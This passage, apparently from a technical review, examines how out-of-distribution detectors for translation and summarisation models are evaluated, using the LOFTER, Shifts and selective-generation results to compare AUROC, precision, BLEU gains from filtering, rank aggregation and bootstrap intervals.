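LOFTER also sets its threshold from IN data, but with a less demanding target. It scores a set of normal inputs, sorts the scores and chooses the lowest threshold that accepts at least 80% of them. With the IN scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, a threshold of 0.3 accepts only 75%, so the threshold has to be 0.6. The detector then catches the OOD inputs at 0.7 and 0.9 and misses those at 0.4 and 0.5, which gives 50% recall and no false alarms. Full recall would require a threshold just below 0.4, which would wrongly flag one normal input.

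Larger samples make the rule more precise. With 1,000 normal inputs, the standard error of the acceptance rate is about 1.3 percentage points. Darrin and colleagues say they use the available training set, but held-out text from the same source would be safer because a model may be unusually confident on sentences it has already seen. That would set a confidence-based threshold too low and reject more than 20% of new traffic.

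The threshold rule controls the share of normal inputs the system rejects, but recall depends on the type of out-of-distribution input. With this rule, the Rényi score catches an average of 83% of foreign sentences across LOFTER's language shifts, but only 7% of the German medical sentences. These recall figures don't measure whether rejecting such sentences improves the translations users receive.

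Precision depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. The table shows the precision at the recall and false-positive rates discussed above, and for a stricter hypothetical detector.

| Detector and threshold | OOD inputs caught | Normal inputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi, German medical text, 95% recall | 95 | 8,118 | 1.2% |
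| Mahalanobis, German medical text, 95% recall | 95 | 3,861 | 2.4% |
| Rényi, average language shift, 80% rule | 83 | 1,980 | 4.0% |
| Hypothetical, 95% recall, 1% false positives | 95 | 99 | 49% |

With a 20% false-positive rate, precision would be only 4.8% even if the detector caught all 100 OOD inputs. That may be acceptable if the system just asks the user to confirm the language, but it would be a poor basis for refusing to translate, since about 20 of every 21 refusals would go to ordinary users. For at least half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate has to be below about 1%.

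AUROC is a weak guide to performance at such strict thresholds. The best recent evidence comes from a related task, detecting AI-written text. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained the language model RoBERTa to separate human from machine writing on one benchmark and tested it on others. They measured AUROC and the share of machine-written text caught with 1% false positives. These are three of their results on FAID, a collection of academic writing:

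| Training benchmark | AUROC on FAID | Machine-written text caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE (mixed domains) | 0.920 | 4.2% |
| IntelLabs (peer reviews) | 0.785 | 34.0% |
| MAGE (mixed domains) | 0.718 | 3.8% |

The detector trained on MIRAGE has by far the highest AUROC but catches only just over 4% of the machine-written text at this threshold. The one trained on peer reviews catches eight times as much, despite its lower AUROC. In a separate test on unfamiliar subjects, Shen and colleagues found that their detector often classified human writing as machine-written with near certainty. If just over 1% of human texts score above every machine-written one, recall at 1% false positives is zero, but the AUROC can still be almost 0.99.

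The same thing could happen to an OOD detector if a small share of normal inputs, such as names or product codes, gets extreme scores. A benchmark can test for this by reporting recall at false-positive rates of 1% and 5%. For similar cases, Richardson and colleagues recommend a partial AUROC, which covers only the part of the curve with low false-positive rates and doesn't depend on the class mix. Their example includes rates up to 10%, which is still too lenient when only one input in a hundred is OOD.

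## Does detecting shifted inputs improve the output?

A detector can separate two corpora well and still lower the average quality of a translation system's output. On LOFTER's German medical pair, the Rényi projection, which compares the model's output probabilities with those for reference sentences, has an AUROC of 0.90. When Darrin and colleagues used it to filter the system's inputs, average BLEU fell from 43.1 to 36.9. The filter removed most of the medicine leaflets, which have a higher average BLEU than the news.

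AUROC increases when leaflets score above news sentences, even if the model translates the leaflets well. Filtering raises average quality only if the rejected outputs are worse on average than the ones that remain. A detector therefore lowers average quality when it rejects unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well and accepts familiar ones that the model handles badly.

### Filtering LOFTER

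For each detector, Darrin and colleagues set a threshold that rejects about 20% of IN inputs, removed every input scoring above it, and averaged BLEU over the rest. The results cover the four domain pairs and the three closest language pairs (Catalan, Portuguese and Afrikaans). Averaged over domain and language shifts, BLEU is 48.1 without filtering, 54.8 with the Rényi score without references, and 55.3 with plain likelihood. Likelihood gives the higher BLEU although it removes only 44% of the OOD inputs, against about 62% for the Rényi score.

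| Detector | Language shifts: OOD removed | Language shifts: BLEU | Domain shifts: OOD removed | Domain shifts: BLEU | All inputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.1 | 0% | 46.2 | 0% |
| Rényi score | 83% | 61.6 | about 41% | 48.0 | 31.8% |
| Likelihood | 65% | 59.7 | 24% | 50.9 | 25.5% |
| Energy | 46% | 55.2 | 18% | 48.9 | 22.7% |
| Average MSP | 31% | 50.8 | about 46% | 42.1 | 25.8% |
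| COMET-QE | 25% | 51.6 | 17% | 46.8 | 20.5% |
| Rényi projection | 57% | 55.6 | 63% | 46.3 | 32.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 60% | 55.3 | 63% | 45.4 | 33.5% |

(The two approximate figures follow from the averages over both kinds of shift.)

On language shifts, the detectors that remove more foreign text generally produce higher BLEU, as expected, since the models translate that text badly. This pattern does not hold on domain shifts, where the projection and the Mahalanobis distance remove the most OOD text without raising BLEU, while likelihood removes a quarter of the OOD text and raises BLEU the most.

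MSP lowers BLEU even on IN inputs, from 53.7 to 52.2. A score with the wrong sign would explain this, so MSP is a poor example of how OOD detection can harm a system, though Darrin and colleagues use it as one. The reference-based detectors on German medical text are a better example because they flagged the text they were supposed to.

### Gains from changing the mix

Average BLEU can rise even if the detector can't tell a good translation from a bad one. Suppose a filter rejects sentences at random within each corpus, but at a higher rate from the corpus with the lower BLEU. Let $\pi$ be the OOD share of the inputs, $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ the rejected shares of each corpus, and $q_{\text{in}}$ and $q_{\text{out}}$ their average BLEU before filtering. The remaining inputs then average

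$$Q_{\text{mix}} = \frac{(1-\pi)(1-r_{\text{in}})\,q_{\text{in}} + \pi(1-r_{\text{out}})\,q_{\text{out}}}{(1-\pi)(1-r_{\text{in}}) + \pi(1-r_{\text{out}})}$$

For Spanish and Catalan, $q_{\text{in}}$ is 59.6, $q_{\text{out}}$ is 15.7 and the overall average is 50.3, so Catalan makes up about 21% of the inputs. The Rényi score rejects 18% of the Spanish and 82% of the Catalan. Random rejection at those rates would give 57.2, and the real filter gives 61.5. The changed mix therefore accounts for 6.9 points of the gain, and the choice of sentences within each corpus accounts for the other 4.3. The same calculation for other results gives:

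| Pair and detector | Change in BLEU | From the mix | From choices within each corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish-Catalan, Rényi score | +11.2 | +6.9 | +4.3 |
| Spanish-Catalan, likelihood | +8.5 | +4.1 | +4.4 |
| German news-medical, Rényi score | +3.2 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| German news-medical, Rényi projection | −6.2 | −3.3 | −2.9 |

On Catalan, the Rényi score beats likelihood only because it removes more Catalan. Within each corpus, the two find bad translations equally well. A perfect language identifier, removing all the Catalan and none of the Spanish, would reach 59.6 by removing 21% of inputs, whereas likelihood reaches 58.8 by removing 27%.

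The mix of IN and OOD inputs also affects the average BLEU before filtering. Darrin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a threshold that keeps 99% of IN inputs. The unfiltered average for language shifts was 43.9, compared with 50.1 in the first experiment, although BLEU on each part of the data was almost unchanged. The average probably fell because OOD text made up about two fifths of the inputs, up from a quarter in the first experiment. Adding more Catalan to a benchmark can therefore be enough to increase the gain from filtering, so benchmark papers should report the results for each corpus and the gain from removing the whole OOD corpus.

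### Is the Rényi score better than likelihood?

Darrin and colleagues conclude that the Rényi score best combines detection with improved output. They argue against likelihood because likelier outputs are better on in-distribution inputs but, they say, worse on OOD inputs. A likelihood filter would therefore discard the OOD sentences that the model handled well.

The evidence consists of correlations between detection scores and three measures of output quality. BERTScore compares the output with a reference translation using a language model's internal vectors, and COMET is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. In the table, a useful Rényi score or distance correlates negatively with quality, while a useful likelihood or COMET-QE score correlates positively.

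| Score | BLEU, IN | BLEU, OOD | BERTScore, IN | BERTScore, OOD | COMET, IN | COMET, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi score | −0.27 | −0.38 | −0.33 | −0.53 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Likelihood | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.25 | −0.23 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Rényi projection | −0.16 | −0.35 | −0.20 | −0.65 | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Mahalanobis | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.12 | −0.29 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| COMET-QE | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.74 |

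Likelihood's correlation changes sign only with BERTScore. It falls almost to zero with BLEU, and it halves but stays positive with COMET. In a separate table for domain shifts, likelihood has the strongest correlations of any detector in nearly every column. Its correlations range from 0.45 to 0.50 on both corpora with all three measures. The Rényi score's correlation with BLEU on the shifted domains is only −0.09.

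After filtering by likelihood, the remaining Afrikaans sentences average 35.9 BLEU, up from 23.8 and close to the 36.5 reached with the Rényi score. Catalan barely improves, from 15.7 to 16.6, and Portuguese gets slightly worse, from 15.4 to 14.7. Filtering by the Rényi score keeps 7% of the Portuguese sentences, which average 38.0. The difference could arise because the model confidently copies some inputs. The objection to likelihood therefore seems right for some foreign languages and wrong for domain shifts.

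The overall comparison is uncertain because both the likelihood detector and the Rényi score may have had an advantage. The extra tuning of the translation model may have improved the likelihood detector's results. The Rényi score's results for individual pairs average 57.1, well above the published summary of 54.8 and also above likelihood's 55.3. For every baseline, the filtered Spanish IN corpus has the same BLEU in all four Spanish pairs, which is expected because the threshold depends only on IN data. For the Rényi score, it ranges from 62.4 to 64.8. The simplest explanation is that the researchers chose the score's settings separately for each pair, which would require examples of the shift. Darrin and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed system can't have its temperature fitted to every possible shift.

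At the stricter threshold, the Rényi score raises BLEU on language shifts from 43.9 to 49.2, while likelihood raises it only to 46.2. On domain shifts, neither raises BLEU by more than half a point. A service that can refuse only 1% of ordinary requests would therefore have some reason to choose the Rényi score for foreign text, but little reason to use either score for unfamiliar subjects. The claim that the Rényi score is better overall depends on treating the removal of OOD text as a benefit in itself.

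### Selective generation

Ren and colleagues evaluate selective generation, in which the system uses a score to predict the quality of each output and abstains when the predicted quality is low, for example by hiding the translation. They plot average output quality against the abstention rate. At a rate of 30%, they remove the 30% of inputs with the worst scores and average the quality of the remaining outputs. A score that predicts quality better gives a higher curve.

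They measure translation quality with BLEURT. For summaries, they paid workers to rate 100 outputs from each of four corpora, because differences in summary style between the corpora make automatic comparison difficult.

Kendall's $\tau$ measures the agreement between a score and output quality. It is the share of output pairs that the score and the quality measure put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. For the summariser trained on BBC articles, $\tau$ between perplexity and the human ratings is 0.256 on BBC articles, 0.186 on CNN and Daily Mail articles, 0.081 on Reddit stories and 0.068 on chat transcripts. With 100 outputs per corpus, the standard error is about 0.07, so the last two values aren't statistically distinguishable from zero.

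This is a serious problem for any system that relies on perplexity to catch its mistakes, since the warning weakens as the summaries get worse. Ren and colleagues therefore combine perplexity with the relative Mahalanobis distance, which measures whether an input looks more like the training data or general web text:

$$\text{PR}_{\text{sum}}(x) = \text{PR}_{\text{perplexity}}(x) + \text{PR}_{\text{OOD}}(x)$$

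PR is the percentile rank. An input at the 90th percentile for distance and the 10th for perplexity gets 100, the same as an input at the 50th percentile for both. The combination requires no quality ratings, but a deployed system would need a fixed sample of inputs to rank new ones against. A linear regression trained on 10% of the data with known quality did about as well.

For translation, the table gives $\tau$ with BLEURT, with signs adjusted so that positive is better.

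| Test set | Perplexity | Relative distance | Combined | COMET without a reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out IN data | 0.309 | 0.147 | 0.321 | 0.184 |
| News, 2014 | 0.337 | 0.091 | 0.361 | 0.397 |
| Law | 0.389 | 0.197 | 0.382 | 0.324 |
| Reddit comments | 0.341 | 0.083 | 0.354 | 0.414 |
| Subtitles | 0.227 | 0.098 | 0.261 | 0.297 |
| IT | 0.225 | −0.060 | 0.154 | 0.174 |
| Medical | 0.224 | 0.013 | 0.230 | 0.253 |
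| Koran | 0.222 | −0.071 | 0.161 | 0.359 |
| All test sets merged | 0.286 | 0.195 | 0.361 | 0.336 |

Perplexity performs worse on four of the specialised domains than on the held-out data, but better on law, news and Reddit. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that the decline is less regular than in summarisation.

On the merged data, combining the scores raises $\tau$ from 0.286 to 0.361. Little of this improvement appears within individual test sets, and on the IT and Koran sets the combination is clearly worse than perplexity alone. The relative distance helps on the merged data because it identifies the Koran as a corpus that the model translates badly, but it is almost no use for predicting which verses the model translates badly. The mix of test sets has the same effect in LOFTER. The combined score benefits a service whose users send all these kinds of text, but a company that translates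 only software manuals would do better with perplexity alone.

The combined score rejects the corpora in an order that fits this explanation. It removes the Koran, Reddit comments and subtitles first, and keeps the legal text and the held-out data longest. The model translates legal text best, so not flagging it is the right decision here, even though AUROC counts this as an error. In summarisation, the CNN and Daily Mail articles with the worst combined scores include two with the "All images are copyrighted" summary.

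The best single score also depends on how many inputs the system can refuse. For translation, perplexity gives better quality than the relative distance until the abstention rate reaches about 65%, after which the relative distance is better. Few services could refuse that many requests. The combined score gives the best or nearly the best quality at almost every rate.

### News, Reddit and the retention curve

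In the Shifts translation task, by Malinin and colleagues, models learn to translate English into Russian from parliamentary and news text. The final test combines news from the website Global Voices with 3,000 sentences from Reddit, which contain slang, profanity, emojis and missing punctuation. Translators at Yandex corrected each Reddit sentence before translating it, so the reference translations are in standard Russian even when the English is nonstandard.

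The main metric is the area under an error-retention curve, which simulates a system that can pass difficult sentences to a perfect human translator. The evaluation replaces the model's translations with the reference translations one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and records the average error over the whole test set. Each replaced sentence counts as zero error. Ren and colleagues' curve averages only the outputs that remain.

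This example has four translations, each with an error from 0 (perfect) to 100 (useless). Score A tracks the errors, while score B detects Reddit text.

| Translation | Source | Error | Score A | Score B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | news | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2 | news | 60 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Reddit | 20 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Reddit | 70 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The average error is 40 when the system retains all four translations. With score A, the human takes translation 4 first, which leaves $(10+60+20)/4 = 22.5$. Replacing translations 2, 3 and 1 in turn gives 7.5, 2.5 and 0. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of

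$$0.25\left(\tfrac{40}{2} + 22.5 + 7.5 + 2.5 + \tfrac{0}{2}\right) = 13.1$$

With score B, the human takes translation 3 first, and the averages are 40, 35, 17.5, 2.5 and 0. The area is 18.75, compared with an average of 20 for random order. Score B therefore reduces the error hardly more than random order does, although it separates Reddit from news perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Score A has an AUROC of only 0.75 but gives the best possible retention curve.

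The second metric, the F1-retention curve, classifies each translation as acceptable or not. Suppose an error of up to 30 is acceptable, so translations 1 and 3 pass. Precision is the share of retained translations that are acceptable, recall is the share of acceptable translations that the system retains, and F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$. If the system retains two translations, it keeps 1 and 3 under score A, for an F1 of 1, and 1 and 2 under score B, for an F1 of 0.5.

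The baselines are a single model and an ensemble of three. Both measure uncertainty by the negative log-likelihood, averaged over five candidate translations.

| Final test set | Single model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, news | 29.5 | 30.1 |
| BLEU, Reddit | 21.0 | 21.5 |
| Area under error-retention curve (lower is better) | 34.80 | 34.57 |
| Area under F1-retention curve (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.38 |
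| F1 at 95% retention | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| AUROC, news against Reddit | 0.79 | 0.80 |

The retention areas look close to what random ordering would achieve. The error measure uses expected GLEU, which averages GLEU, a sentence-level relative of BLEU, over the candidate translations. The ensemble scores 27.2 on it. If the error is 100 minus this score, random ordering gives an area of $72.8/2 = 36.4$. Ordering by the ensemble's uncertainty lowers this area by only 1.8 points, and ordering by the single model's uncertainty lowers that model's random area by the same amount. The ensemble's small advantage on this metric therefore comes from better translations, not better ranking.

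Malinin and colleagues acknowledge that when most errors are of similar size, the area under the error-retention curve depends more on the quality of the model than on the quality of its uncertainty, so they added an F1 version. Whichever area a paper reports, it should also give the values for random and perfect ordering.

The clearest evidence in Shifts that detecting shift and detecting errors are different tasks comes from its weather forecasting section. Shifts compares several uncertainty measures on the same ensemble as it predicts types of precipitation, and the shifted data comes from climates and seasons missing from the training data. Reverse mutual information, which measures disagreement between the ensemble's models, separated the shifted data best, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.66 for plain confidence. Confidence was slightly better at finding errors, with an F1-retention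 area of 58.2% against 56.9%. Someone choosing between the two by AUROC alone would therefore pick the worse one for catching bad forecasts.

### Quality estimation as a rival

Quality estimators are the obvious alternative for withholding bad translations because they are trained to predict quality, but they detect shifted corpora poorly. In Ren and colleagues' translation tests, reference-free COMET has an AUROC between 0.435 and 0.724 for detecting shifted corpora. For selective generation, however, its area under the quality-abstention curve is 0.644, almost the same as the combined score's 0.647 and better than perplexity's 0.627.

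COMET also remains useful on some of the most unfamiliar text. Its $\tau$ on the Koran is 0.359, well above perplexity's 0.222, although perplexity does better on the held-out data. COMET requires a second large network trained on human ratings, whereas the combined score uses numbers the translation model already computed. For a company that can run the extra network, these results give little reason to prefer an OOD detector.

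LOFTER's results are much less favourable, since filtering with COMET-QE raises BLEU by only about one point. The choice of quality measure probably explains much of the disagreement. On LOFTER's OOD inputs, COMET-QE correlates at 0.74 with COMET but only 0.21 with BLEU. The 0.74 is probably too high because COMET-QE and COMET belong to the same family and may share mistakes, and the 0.21 is probably too low because BLEU penalises harmless rewording. Human ratings of LOFTER's outputs would show which measure to trust.

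A quality estimator can also receive unfamiliar input. One trained on ratings of news translations may misjudge translations of software menus or drug leaflets, and its scores may not reveal the problem. Anyone who uses an estimator in a new domain should test it on rated translations from that domain.

Average quality is also a poor measure of rare, dangerous errors. If a leaflet says "do not take with alcohol" and the translation drops the "not", most of the words still match the reference. A filter could raise average BLEU by several points and still let this translation through. A benchmark that tests for such errors needs people to mark them, and should report the share that the system catches at a fixed abstention rate.

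### Should the target be shift or error?

Malinin and colleagues argue for judging uncertainty against a model's errors. They think a model should handle shifted data well where it can and give high uncertainty where it can't, and that a benchmark should reward both. AUROC for detecting shifted inputs can fall when a model improves. Suppose developers train the Russian system until it translates Reddit as well as news and is equally uncertain about both. Users would get better translations, but the AUROC would fall from 0.80 to 0.5, whereas a retention curve would improve because it also reflects translation quality.

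Darrin and colleagues take a position in between. They keep corpus labels as the detection target but also require a detector to improve the system's output, because they think it should remove risky inputs. Their domain results show that the two requirements can conflict.

One reason to detect shift rather than error is that shift is easier to label. The corpus a text comes from is already known, while labeling errors requires reference translations or human ratings for the kinds of text that are hardest to find. The usual signs of error can also fail on unfamiliar input, as perplexity does for summaries of chat transcripts. Detecting that an input is unfamiliar gives a reason to distrust the model's confidence, even if it doesn't show whether a particular output is wrong. Ren and colleagues describe abstaining on all OOD inputs as the most conservative policy, which is reasonable when a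 mistake could injure someone and nobody has tested the model on that kind of text.

For the routine decision of whether to show a translation, predicting error is more useful than detecting shifted inputs, because users care about the quality of the translation and not which corpus the sentence resembles. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that an OOD score can help predict quality when combined with other inputs, and a benchmark can measure how much the score improves the prediction.

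Shift is the better target when the decision depends on the kind of input. For example, a developer may want to know when users start sending a new type of document, so as to collect training data for it. The company that translates for tourists wants to keep medical documents out, so a filter that removes most of the German leaflets works as intended, even though average BLEU falls.

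## How can detectors be compared fairly across scenarios?

LOFTER's summary table covers language, domain and dialogue shifts, and ranks detectors that use a reference set separately from those that don't. Each cell below gives the AUROC, followed by the false-positive rate at 95% recall.

| Detector | Language shifts | Domain shifts | Dialogue shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without a reference set** | | | |
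| Rényi score | 0.95, 25% | 0.85, 62% | 0.79, 64% |
| Fisher-Rao score | 0.93, 28% | 0.81, 67% | 0.76, 68% |
| Energy | 0.89, 44% | 0.79, 78% | 0.65, 76% |
| Average MSP | 0.87, 44% | 0.79, 77% | 0.66, 72% |
| Likelihood | 0.78, 79% | 0.73, 88% | 0.65, 95% |
| COMET-QE | 0.71, 57% | 0.73, 88% | not tested |
| **With a reference set** | | | |
| Rényi projection | 0.88, 34% | 0.86, 50% | 0.86, 52% |
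| Fisher-Rao projection | 0.88, 35% | 0.81, 69% | 0.76, 75% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.92, 26% | 0.78, 59% | 0.84, 55% |

In the first group, the Rényi score performs best on every kind of shift. In the second, the Mahalanobis distance performs best on language shifts and the Rényi projection on the other two. Averaged over the three columns, the Rényi score and the Rényi projection are almost equal, at 0.86 and 0.87, although the score is better at detecting foreign languages and the projection is better at detecting unfamiliar dialogue. It's better to report the scenarios separately, because a translation company, for example, has no use for the dialogue results.

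### What the two groups leave unequal

If a detector with a reference set beats one without, the reference examples may explain the win, rather than the scoring method. Ranking the two groups separately removes this problem. Comparisons between the groups are still informative when the detector without a reference set wins, because extra information can't explain the result. The Rényi score's lead over the Mahalanobis distance on language shifts is an example. The Rényi projection's lead over the Rényi score on dialogue, however, may come from its reference set.

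Detectors within a group still differ in what they need. COMET-QE uses no reference set, but it requires a second large network. The Mahalanobis distance needs hidden states, which a commercial service may not provide, while the projection needs only output probabilities. LOFTER has no detector that uses a background corpus. The relative Mahalanobis distance needs one, with 100,000 extra sentences of web text, so it would belong in a third group rather than the second.

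Detectors also differ in computing time. Darrin and colleagues report 3 milliseconds per input for the Mahalanobis distance and 90 for the projection, which for a million inputs is 50 minutes versus 25 hours. They also report 40 seconds of preparation for the Mahalanobis distance and none for the projection, but a fair comparison would include the time needed to run the translation model on every reference sentence before using the projection.

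Detectors can be compared by listing each one's requirements beside its results. A detector can be ruled out if another one performs better and needs no more data, access or time. This is simpler than splitting the detectors into ever smaller groups, which would leave nothing to compare.

### Tuning without the test shifts

The Rényi score has two settings, the order $\alpha$ and the temperature, and both affect its AUROC. Darrin and colleagues recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ and a temperature of 2, based on results across the language shifts. For the projection, they found that values of $\alpha$ near 0 work best on dialogue shifts. LOFTER tests the detectors on the same shifts, so these choices conflict with the paper's own rule that a detector gets no OOD examples. One pair of settings works fairly well for the Rényi score across datasets, whereas the best temperature for energy and MSP varies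 by dataset. This is a good argument for the Rényi score, but it would be stronger if the researchers had fixed the settings before seeing the test results.

Trying several versions of a method is also a form of tuning. LOFTER's detailed results include six reference-based versions of RAINPROOF and two reference-based baselines, the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity. RAINPROOF's "mean" version averages 0.91 on the six language pairs, compared with 0.88 for the projection in the summary table. On dialogue, "mean" never gets above about 0.70, while the projection averages 0.86. Anyone who chose between the two on language shifts would pick the one that does badly on dialogue. Reporting the better version for each scenario would give 0.91 and 0.86, but no single detector achieves both. Darrin and colleagues avoid this by using the same version throughout their summary.

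The more versions a method has, the more it gains from luck. Suppose $m$ versions are equally good, and each measured AUROC differs from the true value by an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best measured value then exceeds the true one by about

$$c_m\,\sigma, \qquad c_2 \approx 0.56, \quad c_6 \approx 1.27, \quad c_{21} \approx 1.89$$

With $\sigma = 0.03$, the best of six versions looks 0.038 better than it is, and the best of two looks 0.017 better. A method with six versions therefore appears to beat an equally good method with two by about 0.02. The real inflation is usually smaller, because versions tested on the same sentences share much of their error.

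The likelihood baseline in LOFTER runs on a translation model that Darrin and colleagues fine-tuned further, so it doesn't monitor the same model as the other detectors. Extra training can change both the translations and the model's confidence, so a difference in results between likelihood and energy may come from the score or from the model. Running every detector on both the original and the fine-tuned model would separate the two effects.

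It is best to choose settings on shifts that are not in the test. For example, a researcher could choose $\alpha$ and the temperature on a Dutch model that receives Afrikaans, fix them, and then test a Spanish model on Catalan. Tuning on Portuguese and testing on Catalan would be a weaker check, because LOFTER uses the same Spanish model and the same normal sentences for both. If the test includes a domain shift, the tuning set should too, because a choice can transfer badly, as it did with the "mean" version.

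Image researchers already do something similar. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, found that earlier studies had chosen settings on the test images, so they set aside separate OOD images for tuning. For detectors meant to flag images unlike those in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the tuning set has 1,000 images from 20 Tiny ImageNet categories. No test images belong to those categories, but some also come from Tiny ImageNet, so the chosen settings may work less well on images from other sources. Translation benchmarks can avoid this problem by taking tuning and test data from different corpora.

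### Two averages for the Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis distance has an AUROC of 0.92 on language shifts in the summary table, but its results for the six pairs average 0.81. Weighting the pairs by size can't explain the difference, because five of the six values are 0.84 or lower.

The next table repeats the calculation for other detectors. Only the first column of numbers comes directly from the paper's summary. The last column covers only Catalan, Portuguese and Afrikaans, leaving out the three pairs on which the best detectors reach 1.00.

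| Detector | Published summary | Average of six pairs | Worst pair | Average of three close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi score | 0.95 | 0.955 | 0.87 | 0.910 |
| Fisher-Rao score | 0.93 | 0.945 | 0.83 | 0.897 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.888 | 0.77 | 0.800 |
| Likelihood | 0.78 | 0.773 | 0.73 | 0.787 |
| COMET-QE | 0.71 | 0.612 | 0.51 | 0.543 |
| Rényi projection | 0.88 | 0.878 | 0.70 | 0.757 |
| Fisher-Rao projection | 0.88 | 0.875 | 0.69 | 0.750 |
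| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.812 | 0.71 | 0.760 |

Most rows agree to within 0.02, but the exceptions change the ranking. The Mahalanobis distance beats the Rényi projection by 0.04 in the published summary but loses by almost 0.07 in the average of the six pairs, where it also falls behind energy, which needs no reference set. The false-positive rates also reverse, from 26% for the Mahalanobis distance and 34% for the projection in the summary to averages of 53% and 39% in the detailed results.

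Other results have similar discrepancies. The Rényi score averages 0.81 across its four domain results, but the summary lists 0.85. In a separate comparison on "close language shifts", the Rényi score is listed at 0.85, the Mahalanobis distance at 0.70 and COMET-QE at 0.76, but their averages over the three close pairs are 0.91, 0.76 and 0.54.

Until someone reruns the experiment, the per-pair values are the better basis for comparison because readers can at least see which corpora they refer to. Benchmark developers can prevent the problem by publishing every sentence's score and the script that turns the scores into the summary table.

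### Averages, worst cases and ranks

The projection's lead in the six-pair average comes almost entirely from the easy pairs. On the three close pairs, the two detectors are practically tied, at 0.757 and 0.760. A company worried about Catalan being sent to a Spanish system has no reason to prefer either detector based on these results.

A detector's worst result is useful when the type of shift is unpredictable. Likelihood has a better worst result (0.73) than the projection (0.70) or the Mahalanobis distance (0.71), although its average is lower than either's. But the worst result depends on one corpus, which may have bad labels. If LOFTER's German medical text was in the model's training data, a detector could get its worst result there by correctly treating the text as familiar. Adding corpora to a benchmark can't improve the worst result and will often lower it, so comparing worst results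 is fair only on the same list of shifts.

Rank aggregation avoids averaging AUROCs from easy and hard shifts. For each shift, the best detector gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on, and the researcher averages the ranks. For the projection, the Mahalanobis distance and cosine similarity on LOFTER's language pairs, this gives:

| Pair | Rényi projection | Mahalanobis | Cosine similarity |
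|---|---|---|---|
| German-Dutch | 1.00 (rank 1) | 0.82 (2) | 0.60 (3) |
| German-French | 1.00 (1) | 0.84 (2) | 0.61 (3) |
| Spanish-French | 1.00 (1) | 0.93 (2) | 0.57 (3) |
| Dutch-Afrikaans | 0.79 (1) | 0.74 (2) | 0.58 (3) |
| Spanish-Catalan | 0.70 (2) | 0.71 (1) | 0.63 (3) |
| Spanish-Portuguese | 0.78 (2) | 0.83 (1) | 0.66 (3) |
| Average rank | 1.33 | 1.67 | 3.00 |

Ranks don't reflect how much one detector outperforms another, so the Mahalanobis distance's advantage of 0.01 on Catalan counts as much as the projection's advantage of 0.18 on Dutch.

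The Friedman test is a standard way to check whether average ranks differ by more than chance. With $N$ shifts, $k$ detectors and average ranks $\bar R_j$, its statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} \bar R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right)$$

For the table above it is 9.33, which has a probability of about 0.01 if all three detectors are equally good. This result shows only that the three aren't all equal, because cosine similarity comes last every time. It doesn't show that the projection is the best. Conover's test, a follow-up that compares each pair of detectors, finds a clear difference between cosine similarity and each of the other two, but no significant difference between the projection and the Mahalanobis distance ($p \approx 0.29$).

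Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, use these two tests to compare detectors for image classifiers. They report the group of detectors that are not statistically distinguishable from the best one. In the example above, the projection and the Mahalanobis distance would form that group. This approach avoids overstating small differences, but the group depends on how strictly the tests correct for repeated comparisons, and the main results use no correction. A correction would keep every detector already in a group and might add others, so a detector's absence from a group is weaker evidence than its presence.

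Average ranks also depend on which detectors are compared. On the four near-shift tests in *OpenOOD v1.5*, MSP beats the relative Mahalanobis distance twice and loses twice, so both have an average rank of 1.5. A third detector, ViM, comes last in three tests and beats only MSP in the fourth. Including ViM moves MSP to 1.75 and leaves the relative Mahalanobis distance at 1.5, although neither detector's results have changed. A researcher who enters six versions of the same method can unintentionally shift the ranking in the same way. Entering one version of each method and publishing the AUROCs beside the ranks is therefore safer.

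### How certain is a lead?

A paired bootstrap estimates how much a difference between two detectors depends on the particular sentences in the test. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of IN sentences, with replacement, as large as the original set. Do the same for the OOD sentences.
2. Calculate both detectors' AUROCs on this sample and subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times and sort the differences.
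4. Remove the lowest and highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% interval.

Both detectors must use the same sample each time, because some sentences are hard for both. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard errors of the two AUROCs and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

With 1,630 Catalan and 3,000 Spanish sentences, an AUROC near 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.008. If the AUROC estimates for the projection and the Mahalanobis distance have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard error of about 0.008. The 95% interval around the difference of 0.01 runs from about −0.006 to 0.026, so the Catalan test doesn't show which detector is better. Treating the detectors as independent would widen the interval by about 40%. When many sentences come from the same document or meeting,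 the bootstrap should resample whole documents or meetings, because their sentences share vocabulary and style.

This interval shows only how much the result might vary with other Catalan and Spanish sentences, not how well the detectors would do on Galician. A hundred times as many sentences in both languages would make the interval ten times narrower but leave the uncertainty about Galician almost unchanged.

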